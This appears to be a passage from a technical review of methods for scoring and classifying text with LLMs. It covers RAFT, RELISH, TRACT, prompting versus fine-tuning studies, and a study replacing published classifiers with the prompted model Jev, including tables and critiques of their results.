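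The researchers fine-tuned two Gemma-2 models on STSB and on three categories of Amazon reviews, with 10,000 training reviews per category. The table gives the RMSE for the 9-billion-parameter model.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy, generated number | Cross-entropy, average | Regression head | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, wireless products | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Amazon, personal care | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
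| Amazon, music | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| STSB | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

RAFT did best on every dataset, but its lead over the regression head was only 0.01 to 0.03. Most of the gain came from training with squared error, which both methods do. The cross-entropy results on Amazon may understate how well that method can do. On wireless products, training on 10,000 reviews reduced the error of the generated numbers only from 0.89 to 0.78. On music, the standard deviation across three training runs was 0.35, which suggests unstable training.

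When the candidate scores are single digits, RAFT works much like a regression head. It multiplies the probability of each digit by that digit's value, while a head multiplies hidden-state values by learned weights. Lukasik and colleagues tested whether RAFT's advantage comes from what the model already knows about digits. On wireless products, the smaller pretrained Gemma-2 model had an RMSE of 0.47 with RAFT and 0.51 with a head. With random starting weights, the head had the lower RMSE, at 0.94 against 1.85 for RAFT. Letting RAFT learn its own value for each digit brought no improvement.

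### RELISH and the frozen model

A regression head usually takes one summary of the text as input, such as the average of all the hidden states. Su and Lease (2026) argue in *RELISH* that this can lose important details, such as one mistranslated word in a long sentence. Their head starts with a learned vector and updates it three times, each time using attention to gather information from every token's hidden state. A linear layer then converts the final vector to a score. The LLM's weights stay fixed, and the head has about 3.5 million trainable weights.

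They tested it on six datasets: two on sentence similarity, three on translation quality and one on the quality of statistical code. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 27B. The table gives averages over all datasets and models, with three runs of each. The error is RMSE as a percentage of the scale's length.

| Method | Pearson correlation (×100) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Generated number, zero-shot | 55.0 | 25.1 |
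| Generated number, 128 demonstrations | 52.3 | 22.2 |
| RAIL, no training | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| Linear head, LLM frozen | 44.4 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer head, LLM frozen | 56.3 | 17.8 |
| Generated number, LoRA | 57.2 | 18.9 |
| RAIL after LoRA | 61.8 | 17.9 |
| RAFT | 66.1 | 15.7 |
| RELISH, LLM frozen | 72.9 | 12.6 |

RELISH beat RAFT by 6.8 points of correlation and reduced the error by a fifth. The two-layer head had about as many trainable weights as RELISH, so its lower score can't be due to size. The gains were small on sentence similarity, where the overall meaning matters most, and larger on translation quality, where the evidence may lie in a few words.

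The table also shows that correlation can improve while error gets worse, and vice versa. Adding 128 demonstrations lowered the correlation but also lowered the error, probably because the examples showed the model how annotators used the scale. RAIL without training slightly raised both.

The results for ordinary heads conflict with the RAFT experiments, in which a regression head nearly matched RAFT. The results probably differ because Lukasik and colleagues trained the whole model together with the head, using squared error. Su and Lease combined heads with LoRA, but they state that they trained every LoRA variant except RAFT with cross-entropy on the written number. If so, none of the ordinary heads in their comparison used an LLM trained with squared error. LoRA raised the linear head's correlation only from 44.4 to 44.9, which fits this explanation. RELISH is therefore clearly better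 than other heads on a frozen model, but its advantage over an ordinary head trained together with the whole model is unknown.

Su and Lease also criticize RAFT's formula because the probabilities on the grid need not add up to 1. If a model puts 0.9 on score 5 and the remaining 0.1 on words that aren't scores, the formula returns 4.5, so uncertainty about the answer format lowers the predicted score. Training can reduce this problem, and dividing by the total probability on the grid would remove it. In their tests, RAFT was the best method with fewer than 256 training examples, while RELISH did better with more than 512.

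### Reasoning before the score

RAFT predicts the score immediately. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, added chain-of-thought for models that grade chatbot replies from 1 to 5 according to a written rubric. The model writes its reasoning *s*, and the average is then taken over the scores that could follow it. The loss adds the squared error of that average to the usual cross-entropy on the text:

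$$\ell = \lambda\Big(\sum_y p(y \mid x, s)\,y - y^*\Big)^2 - \log p(s, y^* \mid x)$$

The number λ sets the weight of the squared error, and the researchers mostly used 1.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from reasoning written by GPT-4. It then writes its own reasoning for every training example, and the researchers pair this with the original correct scores. In the second stage, they train the original model on the new reasoning.

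They trained on about 100,000 examples scored by GPT-4 and tested Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of chatbot replies. The table gives Mistral's average Pearson correlation.

| Training loss | Reasoning in the training data | Final score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | None | Generated | 0.488 |
| Cross-entropy | GPT-4's | Generated | 0.557 |
| RAFT | None | Average | 0.623 |
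| TRACT's loss | GPT-4's | Average | 0.556 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Generated | 0.521 |
| Cross-entropy | The model's own | Average | 0.617 |
| TRACT's loss (full method) | The model's own | Average | 0.650 |

Without reasoning, switching from cross-entropy and generated scores to RAFT added 0.135. Adding reasoning to RAFT added another 0.027, but only when the model trained on its own reasoning. About two-thirds of that gain came from MT Bench, which has only 320 replies. On Feedback Bench, which most resembles the training data, TRACT and RAFT scored nearly the same (0.931 and 0.932).

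Training on GPT-4's reasoning failed because the model had to use its own reasoning at test time. After the first stage, its RMSE on the training examples was 0.12 when given GPT-4's reasoning and 0.63 with its own. After the second stage, the RMSE was 0.45 both with the reasoning it had trained on and with new reasoning it generated. TRACT's experiments did not include a regression head, so they can't show whether reasoning would also beat a good head.

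Zhang and colleagues report a larger gap for Mistral, 0.556 for RAFT and 0.632 for TRACT. But their version of RAFT includes GPT-4's reasoning, so the gap mainly reflects whose reasoning the model learned from. Their method, REAL, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each text, and training favours those that lead to an average close to the correct score. This raised Mistral's correlation to 0.679, compared with 0.641 when training began from the same starting point but rewarded only exact matches.

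### Digits or a single output

Song and Bahri (2025) defend plain cross-entropy on digits in *Decoding-based Regression*. They attached a small decoder to a neural network and trained it to write a number one digit at a time. Each digit narrows the range, so three digits distinguish 1,000 levels with ten symbols, while a classifier would need 1,000 classes. The decoder's probabilities also describe a whole distribution. If half of an essay's graders would give it 1 and half would give it 5, the decoder can represent that split, but a head trained with squared error predicts 3.

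More digits also require more data. For *k* binary digits and *N* training examples, Song and Bahri showed that the error in the estimated distribution is approximately

$$\frac{c}{4^k} + \frac{2^k}{N}$$

where *c* depends on how sharply the distribution changes. Extra digits reduce the first term by making the levels finer, but they increase the second because fewer examples fall in each level. In a test with 1,024 examples and more than nine binary digits, the decoder did better than this formula predicts, while a classifier over the same levels followed it closely. The decoder may have a tendency to learn smooth distributions, which would help when examples are scarce.

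The decoder ranked test cases better than a regression head on most real prediction tasks with up to 10,000 training examples. On artificial functions, it was slightly ahead with 5 or 10 input variables and slightly behind with 15 or 20. Its main weakness is that a wrong early digit can produce an enormous number, and a few of these can badly skew an average. Having the decoder write each number several times and taking a majority vote on each digit reduced the problem.

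These tasks used tabular data, and the decoder had one token per digit and could write only valid numbers. An LLM may split numbers into less convenient tokens. A score on a five-point scale is also a single digit, so the advantage of using several digits disappears.

For text, the experiments support training with squared error when the benchmark reports squared error or correlation. RAFT is better supported with a few hundred examples or fewer, and a head that uses all the tokens is promising with more. Cross-entropy on the written score is still useful when the benchmark reports accuracy or when users need several metrics from one model, because the most likely score, the median and the mean can all be computed from the model's probabilities.

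## Prompting and fine-tuning given the same labelled examples

Every fine-tuning method needs labelled texts, which a researcher could instead put in a prompt. Many early studies comparing these two uses also used a different model for each. *Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and saw a few demonstrations, with RoBERTa-large, an encoder with about 350 million weights trained on full datasets. GPT-3 performed much better on test texts that differed from the examples. Prompting might have caused this, but so might the 500-fold difference in size or the difference in data.

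That study compared two systems that someone might deploy. If the question is which one to use, the comparison can be fair even if the systems differ in everything. To find out what fine-tuning itself contributes, researchers need to adapt one model both ways with the same labels, as Bertsch and colleagues tried to do with Llama-2. If a small fine-tuned encoder beats a large prompted model, that is a good reason to use the encoder, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning is the better method, because the large model might beat both if it were fine-tuned.

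### One model adapted in two ways

In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared prompting and fine-tuning at the same model sizes. They used seven of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion weights, all trained on the same text. Each model received 16 labelled examples, either as demonstrations in the prompt or as training data. The researchers repeated this with ten random sets of examples. Fine-tuning trained the model to answer with a label word such as "Yes" or "No", and both methods used option scoring to pick the answer.

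The main task was to decide whether one text implies another. The in-domain test used text pairs from the same benchmark as the labelled examples, either RTE or the larger MNLI. The out-of-domain test used pairs from HANS, a benchmark designed to detect models that rely on shared words. For instance, "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", although the words are the same. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on HANS.

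A model changes during fine-tuning, so the researchers had to choose which saved version to test. The table uses the version with the highest in-domain accuracy. It shows fine-tuning accuracy minus prompting accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means prompting did better.

| Models compared | RTE, in domain | RTE examples, tested on HANS | MNLI, in domain | MNLI examples, tested on HANS |
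|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, both methods | +8 | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion, both methods | +8 | +3 | +8 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion, both methods | +1 | +12 | −1 | +9 |
| 13 billion, both methods | 0 | +11 | −3 | +8 |
| 30 billion, both methods | +1 | −2 | −6 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned 350 million, prompted 30 billion | −4 | −9 | −9 | −7 |

The last row compares models of different sizes, as the early studies did. The prompted 30-billion-parameter model beats the small fine-tuned one by 7 to 9 points on HANS, but it beats a fine-tuned model of its own size by only 2 points or not at all. Most of the apparent out-of-domain advantage of prompting therefore came from comparing a large model with a small one.

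Fine-tuning's large leads at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters are less impressive than they look, because prompted models of those sizes scored only about 50 to 54% on HANS, close to guessing. At 30 billion parameters, where prompting clearly did better than guessing, the two methods were about equal out of domain, and prompting was ahead in domain on MNLI.

Fine-tuning also used more labels than the 16 in its training set, because Mosbach and colleagues chose among the saved versions of each model by scoring them on the full evaluation data. When they chose by accuracy on HANS itself, fine-tuning the 30-billion-parameter model beat prompting by 6 points with RTE examples and 10 with MNLI examples. When they kept the last version instead, models trained on MNLI usually did badly on HANS. In an experiment with 128 training examples, 50 labelled HANS pairs were enough to identify a good version,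 but that is still about three times the 16 labels each method received in the main comparison. The results are good evidence that prompting has no general advantage out of domain, but they don't show that fine-tuning would do better with 16 labels in total.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, ran a newer test that gave both methods the same examples, using 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. They replaced natural text with strings of symbols generated by artificial grammars, which no model could have seen in pretraining. A model passed if it gave valid strings a higher probability than invalid ones. With the best settings for each method, fine-tuning usually beat prompting on new strings from the same grammar, and the two did equally well on strings from other grammars. On MNLI, they found that fine-tuning did better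 out of domain, as Mosbach and colleagues had.

Artificial strings prevent contamination, but they also prevent a model from using what it already knows about words like "positive" or "sports". Prompting works on ordinary text largely because of that knowledge, so this test probably understates how well prompting can classify such text.

### The number of labels a small model needs

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) asked how many labels a small fine-tuned model needs to match a prompted LLM. They tested eight models on eight datasets. The small models were the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, and the prompted models ranged from a small Flan-T5 to Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters and GPT-4o-mini. The training sets grew from one text per class to the full dataset. They repeated fine-tuning 100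 times and prompting 10 or 20 times, with new random choices of data and examples.

They defined two break-even points. At the first, the average macro-F1 of fine-tuning, $\bar F_{\text{ft}}$, rises above that of prompting, $\bar F_{\text{p}}$. The second also counts the standard deviation between runs, $s$:

$$\bar F_{\text{ft}} - s_{\text{ft}} > \bar F_{\text{p}} + s_{\text{p}}$$

The table compares the best fine-tuned encoder with the best prompted model and gives the number of labels at each point. "Never" means that even the full dataset was not enough.

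| Dataset | Classes | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, with variation | Few-shot, average | Few-shot, with variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 350 | 900 | 9,000 | 20,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning?) | 2 | 350 | 500 | 375 | 700 |
| CoLA (grammatical?) | 2 | 350 | 700 | 500 | never |
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 2 | 4,250 | 6,000 | 5,000 | never |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 | 60 | 300 | 800 |
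| TREC (question types) | 6 | 30 | 50 | 250 | 600 |
| SNIPS (user intents) | 7 | 30 | 40 | 50 | never |
| DBPedia (topics) | 14 | 40 | 40 | 50 | 100 |

Pecher and colleagues report that fine-tuning needs about 100 labels on average to match prompting, but this number is a poor guide to any single task. In the table, the median is 195 labels against zero-shot prompting and about 340 against few-shot prompting. The means are 680 and about 1,940 because two datasets need thousands of labels. The published average is probably lower because it includes comparisons with weaker prompted models.

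The number of labels needed is highest on BoolQ against zero-shot prompting and on SST-2 against few-shot prompting. BoolQ requires a model to understand a passage and a question about it, and BERT did worse than most of the other methods even with the full dataset. Sentiment classification, the task in SST-2, is easier, but an LLM has already learned a lot about sentiment in pretraining and does very well with a few demonstrations. The four datasets with more classes need far fewer labels, probably because topic and intent classes differ in vocabulary, which a small encoder can learn quickly. DBPedia needs 40 labels, which is only about three per class.

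Accounting for variation between runs typically doubles or triples the number of labels needed to break even. At the first break-even point, which ignores this variation, the two methods have the same average score, so a study that runs each once could easily find either ahead. At the second, which accounts for it, a single run of each would still rank them wrongly about 8% of the time if both methods vary equally and their scores follow a normal distribution. A study with one run per method therefore needs a much larger gap between the scores than the averages suggest to rank the methods reliably.

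The second point can be missing even when fine-tuning succeeds. On SNIPS, an encoder fine-tuned on 50 labels matched few-shot prompting, but even 15,000 labels were not enough to separate the two methods by this rule. Llama 3 did about as well there as the fine-tuned encoders, so the methods appear to be close to tied.

The break-even numbers also depend on the quality of the prompts. The researchers developed one prompt format using Mistral-7B and used it for every model. A better prompt for each model could have raised the number of labels fine-tuning needed to break even. Some of the prompted models may also have been trained on these benchmarks. On AG News, the strongest few-shot model was Flan-T5, the smallest of the prompted models. RoBERTa needed 300 labels to beat it but only 50 to beat the largest ones.

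In a further experiment that reduces the difference between models, Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned Flan-T5, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B to generate the label, then tested them with and without demonstrations. With only ten labelled texts, these models scored close to what they reached with the full dataset. Fine-tuned encoders needed 20,000 labelled texts on SST-2 to match them. Much of the encoders' need for labels therefore comes from their smaller size and more limited pretraining rather than from fine-tuning itself.

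### What three newer studies held equal

Three studies compare fine-tuning and prompting on more practical tasks, but none gave both methods the same number of labelled examples. *Are LLMs Enough for Hyperpartisan, Fake, Polarized and Harmful Content Detection?* (Maggini, Merzougui and colleagues, 2025) covers ten datasets in five languages. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) covers sentiment, topic and genre classification. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) classifies Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey.

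| Study | Same model? | Labels for fine-tuning | Labels in the prompt | Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosbach and colleagues | Yes | 16, plus evaluation data to choose a version | 16 | Fixed training settings; several prompt patterns |
| Pecher and colleagues | Mostly no | One per class up to the full dataset | None, or as many as helped | Fixed training settings; one shared prompt format |
| Maggini and colleagues | Yes, for three decoders | 645 to 45,066 | At most ten per class | Fixed LoRA settings; prompts adjusted by hand on training data |
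| Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues | No | 1,772 to about 30,000 | None | Ready-made encoders; one prompt per task for all LLMs |
| von der Heyde and colleagues | Yes, for GPT-4o | 4,048 | 22 at most | Mostly default training settings; three kinds of prompt |

### Political content in five languages

Maggini and colleagues both prompted and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen2.5-7B to detect fake news, extremely partisan news, political leaning and harmful tweets. They report that fine-tuning did better in 28 of 33 cases, although three models and ten datasets make only 30 pairs. They conclude in the abstract of the version published in May 2026 that fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" prompting.

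Some of these wins are doubtful. Half of the articles in the Spanish fake-news test set are fake, so random guessing would give about 50% accuracy. With a zero-shot prompt, Llama got 21% and Mistral-Nemo 14.5%. Maggini and colleagues attribute the poor results to the models' lack of world knowledge, but that alone does not push accuracy so far below chance. The models must have consistently given the opposite label or written many answers that the parser couldn't read. If all of Mistral-Nemo's answers were readable, swapping its two labels would raise its accuracy to 85.5%, well above the 72.5% it reached after fine-tuning. All three models were also below chance on the Portuguese fake-news set, so up to six of the comparisons may reflect a fault in the prompt or the scoring.

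The evidence is stronger for political leaning, which has three classes and more than 17,000 training texts per dataset. On one of these datasets, Llama's F1 was 0.80 after fine-tuning and 0.47 with three demonstrations per class. Fine-tuning used far more labelled examples than the prompt did, so these results cannot show how much a longer prompt would have narrowed the gap.

Prompting did better mainly where there was little training data. On a set of partisan news articles with 645 training texts, Qwen scored 0.81 when prompted with a detailed description of the classes and 0.68 after fine-tuning. RoBERTa-large reached 0.87 from the same 645 texts, so they were enough to learn the task. The fixed fine-tuning settings, with three passes through the data and a LoRA rank of 8, may have suited Qwen badly.

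### Ready-made encoders for South Slavic languages

In the South Slavic study, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues compared systems that people could download or buy. They tested nine zero-shot LLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, against an existing fine-tuned encoder for each task. They used 14 test sets, three in English and the rest in Croatian, Serbian, Bosnian, Slovenian and Macedonian. The average rank across all the sets was 2.3 for GPT-5, 2.4 for GPT-4o and 3.2 for the encoders, where 1 is best.

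When classifying the sentiment of parliamentary speeches, most LLMs matched or beat an encoder trained on 13,000 human-labelled sentences. This result is consistent with the high break-even number on SST-2 and suggests that, for sentiment, thousands of labels may not be enough for a small model to match a strong prompted one.

The encoders beat most of the LLMs on genre and topic. The genre encoder was trained on 1,772 human-labelled texts. Its largest lead was on the South Slavic test sets, which contain only 80 texts each and leave out many ambiguous cases, so its lead may be smaller on ordinary web pages.

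The topic results need a different interpretation because, as Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues note, LLMs had labelled the training data for both topic encoders. For parliamentary speeches, GPT-4o labelled all of the roughly 30,000 training texts with a zero-shot prompt. That encoder is therefore as much a cheaper imitation of a prompted model as a competitor to one, and its good results are not evidence for the value of human labels.

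The imitation may still be the best option for anyone choosing a system, because it is faster. The encoder for parliamentary topics took 0.02 seconds per text, while most of the LLMs took 0.6 to 1.4 seconds and GPT-5 took 5.5. Most LLMs were therefore 30 to 70 times slower, although the paper states three to seven times. The study ran each model only once on each dataset, so small differences in rank could be due to chance.

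### Reasons for answering a German survey

Von der Heyde and colleagues used 5,072 short answers that two human coders had sorted into 22 categories, such as interest, money and duty. GPT-4o reached a macro-F1 of 0.71 with one demonstration per category and 0.87 after fine-tuning on 4,048 answers. The researchers tested the fine-tuned model on the remaining 1,024 answers and the prompted model on all 5,072. The two test sets had nearly the same mix of categories, so using different test sets is unlikely to explain the 16-point gap, though the scores for the rarest categories are based on very few answers.

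Much of the gain came from the categories "no reason" and "other". The coders had put replies such as "don't know" and "xxx" under "no reason", but GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no valid category for more than 60% of the answers in that class. Fine-tuning taught it this convention. A clearer prompt might have taught it part of the convention without thousands of labels.

Earlier work by Haensch and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older method that separates classes using features such as word counts, on a similar number of labels, about 5,000 answers from the same survey. Its median F1 across categories was 0.83, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o with its best prompt and 0.88 for the fine-tuned GPT-4o. This much simpler model therefore achieved 11 of the 16 points that fine-tuning gained over prompting, which suggests that the labels mattered more than the method of adapting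 GPT-4o. Both trained models may also have benefited from repetition, because the survey asked the same people the same question every year and many probably gave similar answers.

Von der Heyde and colleagues did not try a prompt with hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. The answers are usually a few words long, so a long context window could hold a large share of the training set. Giving GPT-4o those examples would have shown how much of the gain from fine-tuning requires changing the model's weights.

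## Replacing the classifiers of 24 published papers with prompted models

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, studied how often a prompted model can replace a published classifier, and what goes wrong when it can't. In each of 24 language-processing papers, they replaced the predictor (the model that outputs labels, scores or rankings) with a prompted model. They kept each paper's data splits and metric.

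### A model that returns only probabilities

The replacement was Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. A user sends Jev a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of allowed answers. Jev returns a probability for every answer and writes no text. For the film review, a user could ask a yes/no question ("Is this review positive?"), a choice question with named options, or a score question with ordered levels, such as one to five stars. TypeSafe charges $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Other companies soon released similar models, and researchers call models of this kind typed decision models.

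These models do much the same thing as option scoring. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes the two as the same operation, except that developers train a decision model specifically for it. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) reviewed 28 early papers and found no sign that the new interface is more accurate than reading label probabilities from an ordinary LLM. Results with Jev are therefore useful evidence about prompting in general. But TypeSafe has not published Jev's architecture or training data, so outsiders can't tell why it does well on one task and badly on another.

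More accurate models than Jev are available for prompting. In a study of social-science annotation that Tang and Zheng review, the best of 19 LLMs on each task beat Jev's macro-F1 by a median of 11.6 points. Picking the best LLM after seeing the results exaggerates this gap, but a stronger prompted model would probably have matched more of the 24 papers' methods.

### Choosing the papers and the questions

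Šuppa and Kopčan screened 18,201 papers from four conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL), dated January 2024 to September 2026. A paper was eligible if its model chose from a fixed set of labels, a scale or a list of candidates, and its authors had released enough material to repeat the evaluation. Before seeing any model output, they picked 24 papers by hand to cover different subjects, kinds of output and levels of difficulty. They expected 15 of these to be hard cases. The share of methods that Jev can replace in this sample is therefore not an estimate for the whole field, where it may well be higher.

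The researchers obtained 46 English test sets from 23 of the 24 papers and couldn't rebuild comparable test data for the other. They wrote a zero-shot question for each set, taking the instructions from the paper's prompt or annotation guidelines and copying the paper's label definitions word for word. They finalized each question before running it on any test text.

They count a method as replaced if Jev scores higher than the published result or at most 0.5 points lower on a 100-point scale. This rule doesn't account for chance, so they also ran significance tests.

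### Twelve matches in 46 test sets

Jev met the 0.5-point rule on 12 of the 46 test sets. The table shows some of the matches and failures. Each set has its own metric, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Test set | Task | Did the method learn from the paper's labels? | Jev | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiNose True-False | Is a statement true? | No | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| XSTest | Did a chatbot refuse a request? | No | 87.0 | 80.4 |
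| SciPrompt SDPRA | Which of 7 computer-science fields? | Yes | 91.3 | 90.7 |
| BIORC800 | What role does a sentence play in an abstract? | Yes | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| EZ-STANCE A | Is a tweet for, against or neutral? | Yes | 60.7 | 81.2 |
| LifeTox | Is a piece of advice safe? | Yes | 78.4 | 96.5 |
| TTP mapping TRAM | Which of 737 hacking techniques? | Yes | 44.0 | 77.0 |

Whether Jev matched or beat a published method depended mostly on whether that method was trained on the paper's labels. Jev matched or beat all 8 methods that were not, but only 4 of the 38 that were. Two of those four were trained on only a few examples (5-shot and 50-shot). The other two, for BIORC800 and SciPrompt SDPRA, were fine-tuned on the full training data.

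Šuppa and Kopčan also report that Jev replaced the published method on five of the six test sets with two labels. None of those five methods had learned from its paper's labels, so these results don't show that two-label tasks no longer need a trained classifier. On LifeTox, the only two-label set where the published method had learned from the paper's labels, Jev lost by 18 points.

The researchers tested significance by repeatedly resampling Jev's test items. Jev scored significantly above the published result on 8 sets and significantly below it on 30, and the other 8 were inconclusive. An equivalence test with a 1-point margin did not establish equivalence on any set. Even on BIORC800, where both scored 90.8, the 160 test abstracts were too few to rule out a 1-point difference. The tests treat most published scores as exact because the papers gave no margins of error, so the true uncertainty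 is larger.

Nobody tested Jev for contamination, and some of its matches with the published methods may be on texts it saw in training. Contamination would normally raise Jev's scores, though, so it can't explain the 30 significant losses. Other decision models also had similar losses. A model's result on each set falls into one of three groups: it matches the published method, scores below it but at least level with an ordinary prompted LLM, or scores below both. Decision models from Cloudflare, OpenAI and Microsoft fell into the same group as Jev on 37 to 41 of the 45 sets they ran on.

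### Rules missing from the label names

Šuppa and Kopčan assigned a main cause to each of the 34 sets where Jev fell short, and blamed an annotation convention for 18 of them. Their clearest example is SMARTER Implicit Hate, which has 900 social-media posts sorted into six kinds of implicit hate speech. The annotators used the label "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promote hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group, even if the posts don't call for violence. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, while the annotators had given it to 150, so Jev could have found at most 57% of the class. Its macro-F1 was 41.9, compared with 60.0 for the published method.

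TREC, the benchmark of question types, contains a similar rule. Cui, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *From Errors to Rules*, found that its annotators had filed questions about companies and other organizations under "human beings". Their software inferred this rule from a single misclassified question about a Japanese electronics company and added it to the prompt, which corrected the classification of more than 25 test questions.

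Other attributions are less certain. An LLM drafted the cause for each of the 34 sets, and one researcher checked the drafts and changed seven. The researchers could also name a convention as the cause merely because the meaning of the labels depended on the dataset's guidelines, which is true of many datasets. They put 11 sets under other or unclear causes, and 4 under very large label sets with uninformative names.

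The remaining shortfall came from the decision rule. On one test set built from CLINC150, a benchmark of 150 user intents, Jev's most likely intent was correct 92.6% of the time, but its official score was 0. The published method uses the probabilities to choose a set of plausible intents for each request, and the score is the percentage of requests whose set contains only one intent. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, so the correct intent sometimes got a probability of exactly zero. This happened on 1.8% of the texts used to set the threshold, more than the 1% the method tolerates, so every set had to contain all the intents. Microsoft's model, which doesn't round to two decimals, scored 84.9.

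### Writing the rules into the prompt

If missing conventions cause errors, adding them to the prompt should remove some of those errors. Šuppa and Kopčan took 65 sentences, each stating a convention, from prompts that an automated search had produced. Adding these sentences to the original questions raised the score by an average of 2.5 points (95% interval 0.9 to 4.4). Both versions included a label-bias correction fitted to labelled examples, so the gain doesn't come from learning how common each label is.

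On EZ-STANCE A, sentences from two of three search runs each added more than 9 points, but on most other datasets the average gain was 4 points or less. Deleting the sentences from the improved prompts lowered performance by 1.3 points, a drop that was not significant and not clearly larger than the drop from deleting the same amount of other text. The complete improved prompts added 14.4 points, so most of their benefit came from something other than these sentences.

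A fine-tuned model may score higher than a prompted one because fine-tuning brings out an ability that the prompt failed to elicit, or because it teaches the model rules specific to the dataset. In the second case, a prompted model could understand every post perfectly and still score lower. The gain of 2.5 points shows that such rules explain some of the gap. They could explain more than 2.5 points of it, because an LLM wrote the sentences after seeing a limited number of examples and may have missed or misstated what the annotators did.

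Models can also fail to apply a rule in the prompt. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* found that several decision models, and Qwen2.5-7B with option scoring, tended to follow a label's name even when the prompt gave it a different definition. In an experiment that Tang and Zheng describe, swapping the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions lowered Jev's score for ranking the cases correctly from 0.815 to 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. The same tendency works against a prompt that defines "Incitement to Violence" to include non-violent posts, while fine-tuning can change what the model associates with the label.

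Stating the annotators' rule in the prompt achieved little on TB-Dense, a dataset for classifying the time order of two events in a news story. The annotators chose "vague" unless they were 80% confident of a specific order, and the original question quoted this rule. The search replaced that question with a shorter one that omits the rule, and the score rose from 54.4 to 62.4. Most of that gain came from correcting the original question's label bias, which alone raised the score to 60.0.

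### GEPA and the search for better questions

Published methods benefit from tuning, so Šuppa and Kopčan also tuned Jev's questions. They built on GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. GEPA leaves the model's weights unchanged and works in a loop:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, which at first contains only the user's own prompt.
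2. It runs the prompt on a few training examples.
3. An LLM reads the answers along with feedback on what was wrong, and rewrites the prompt.
4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set.

GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score, but during the search it also keeps prompts that are best on only some examples. Suppose one prompt classifies 90 of 100 validation reviews correctly and another only 80, but the second gets five ironic reviews right that the first gets wrong. GEPA keeps both, because rewriting only the first would lose whatever the second does well. The more examples a prompt scores best on, including ties, the more often GEPA picks it to rewrite.

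GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2 on six tasks, including multi-step question answering and mathematics. MIPROv2, which searches over instructions and demonstrations together, reached 58.7. The benefit looks smaller for ordinary classification. Cui and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight benchmarks with 200 training and 100 validation texts each. GEPA averaged 85.4%, compared with 85.6% for a prompt with 20 random demonstrations. Their own method, which writes rules from groups of errors, also averaged 85.6%, but it did best on TREC, with 90.0% against GEPA's 85.3%. Optimization seems most useful when one missing rule explains many errors.

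Ordinary GEPA scores a question by how often the model's label is correct. But if a question leads Jev to rate every two-, three- and four-star review one star too high, Jev's accuracy on those reviews is zero even though its answers contain all the information needed to predict the correct rating. Šuppa and Kopčan's search therefore fits a logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, to Jev's answers on 400 labelled texts and scores the question by how well that classifier predicts held-out labels.

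In each of four rounds, an LLM receives the four best questions and the eight texts with the worst predictions, and proposes 20 new questions. The search then tries combinations and uses the validation set to choose among them. It can also add eight similar labelled examples to the prompt for each text, which it did in 6 of 13 cases. The final system therefore combines prompting, retrieval and a small trained classifier, but Jev's weights never change.

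### Measuring the share of the gap closed

To compare results across metrics, Šuppa and Kopčan calculated how much of the distance between Jev's prompt-only score and the published score each method covered:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{prompt-only score}}{\text{published score} - \text{prompt-only score}}$$

On EZ-STANCE A, Jev scored 60.7 with the prompt alone and 77.0 with optimized questions, while the published method scored 81.2. Optimizing the questions closed about 80% of the gap between the prompt alone and the published method: (77.0 − 60.7) / (81.2 − 60.7) = 16.3 / 20.5.

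The measure can make small gains look large. On SciPrompt S2ORC, where models sort scientific abstracts into fields, a gain of 2.7 points closed 72% of the gap. On Re3-Sci, where they classify why authors edited a sentence, a gain of 7.2 points closed 41%. The share of the gap closed can also exceed 100% if the new score is higher than the published one, or fall below zero if the new score is lower than the prompt-only score.

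### Results with 500 training labels

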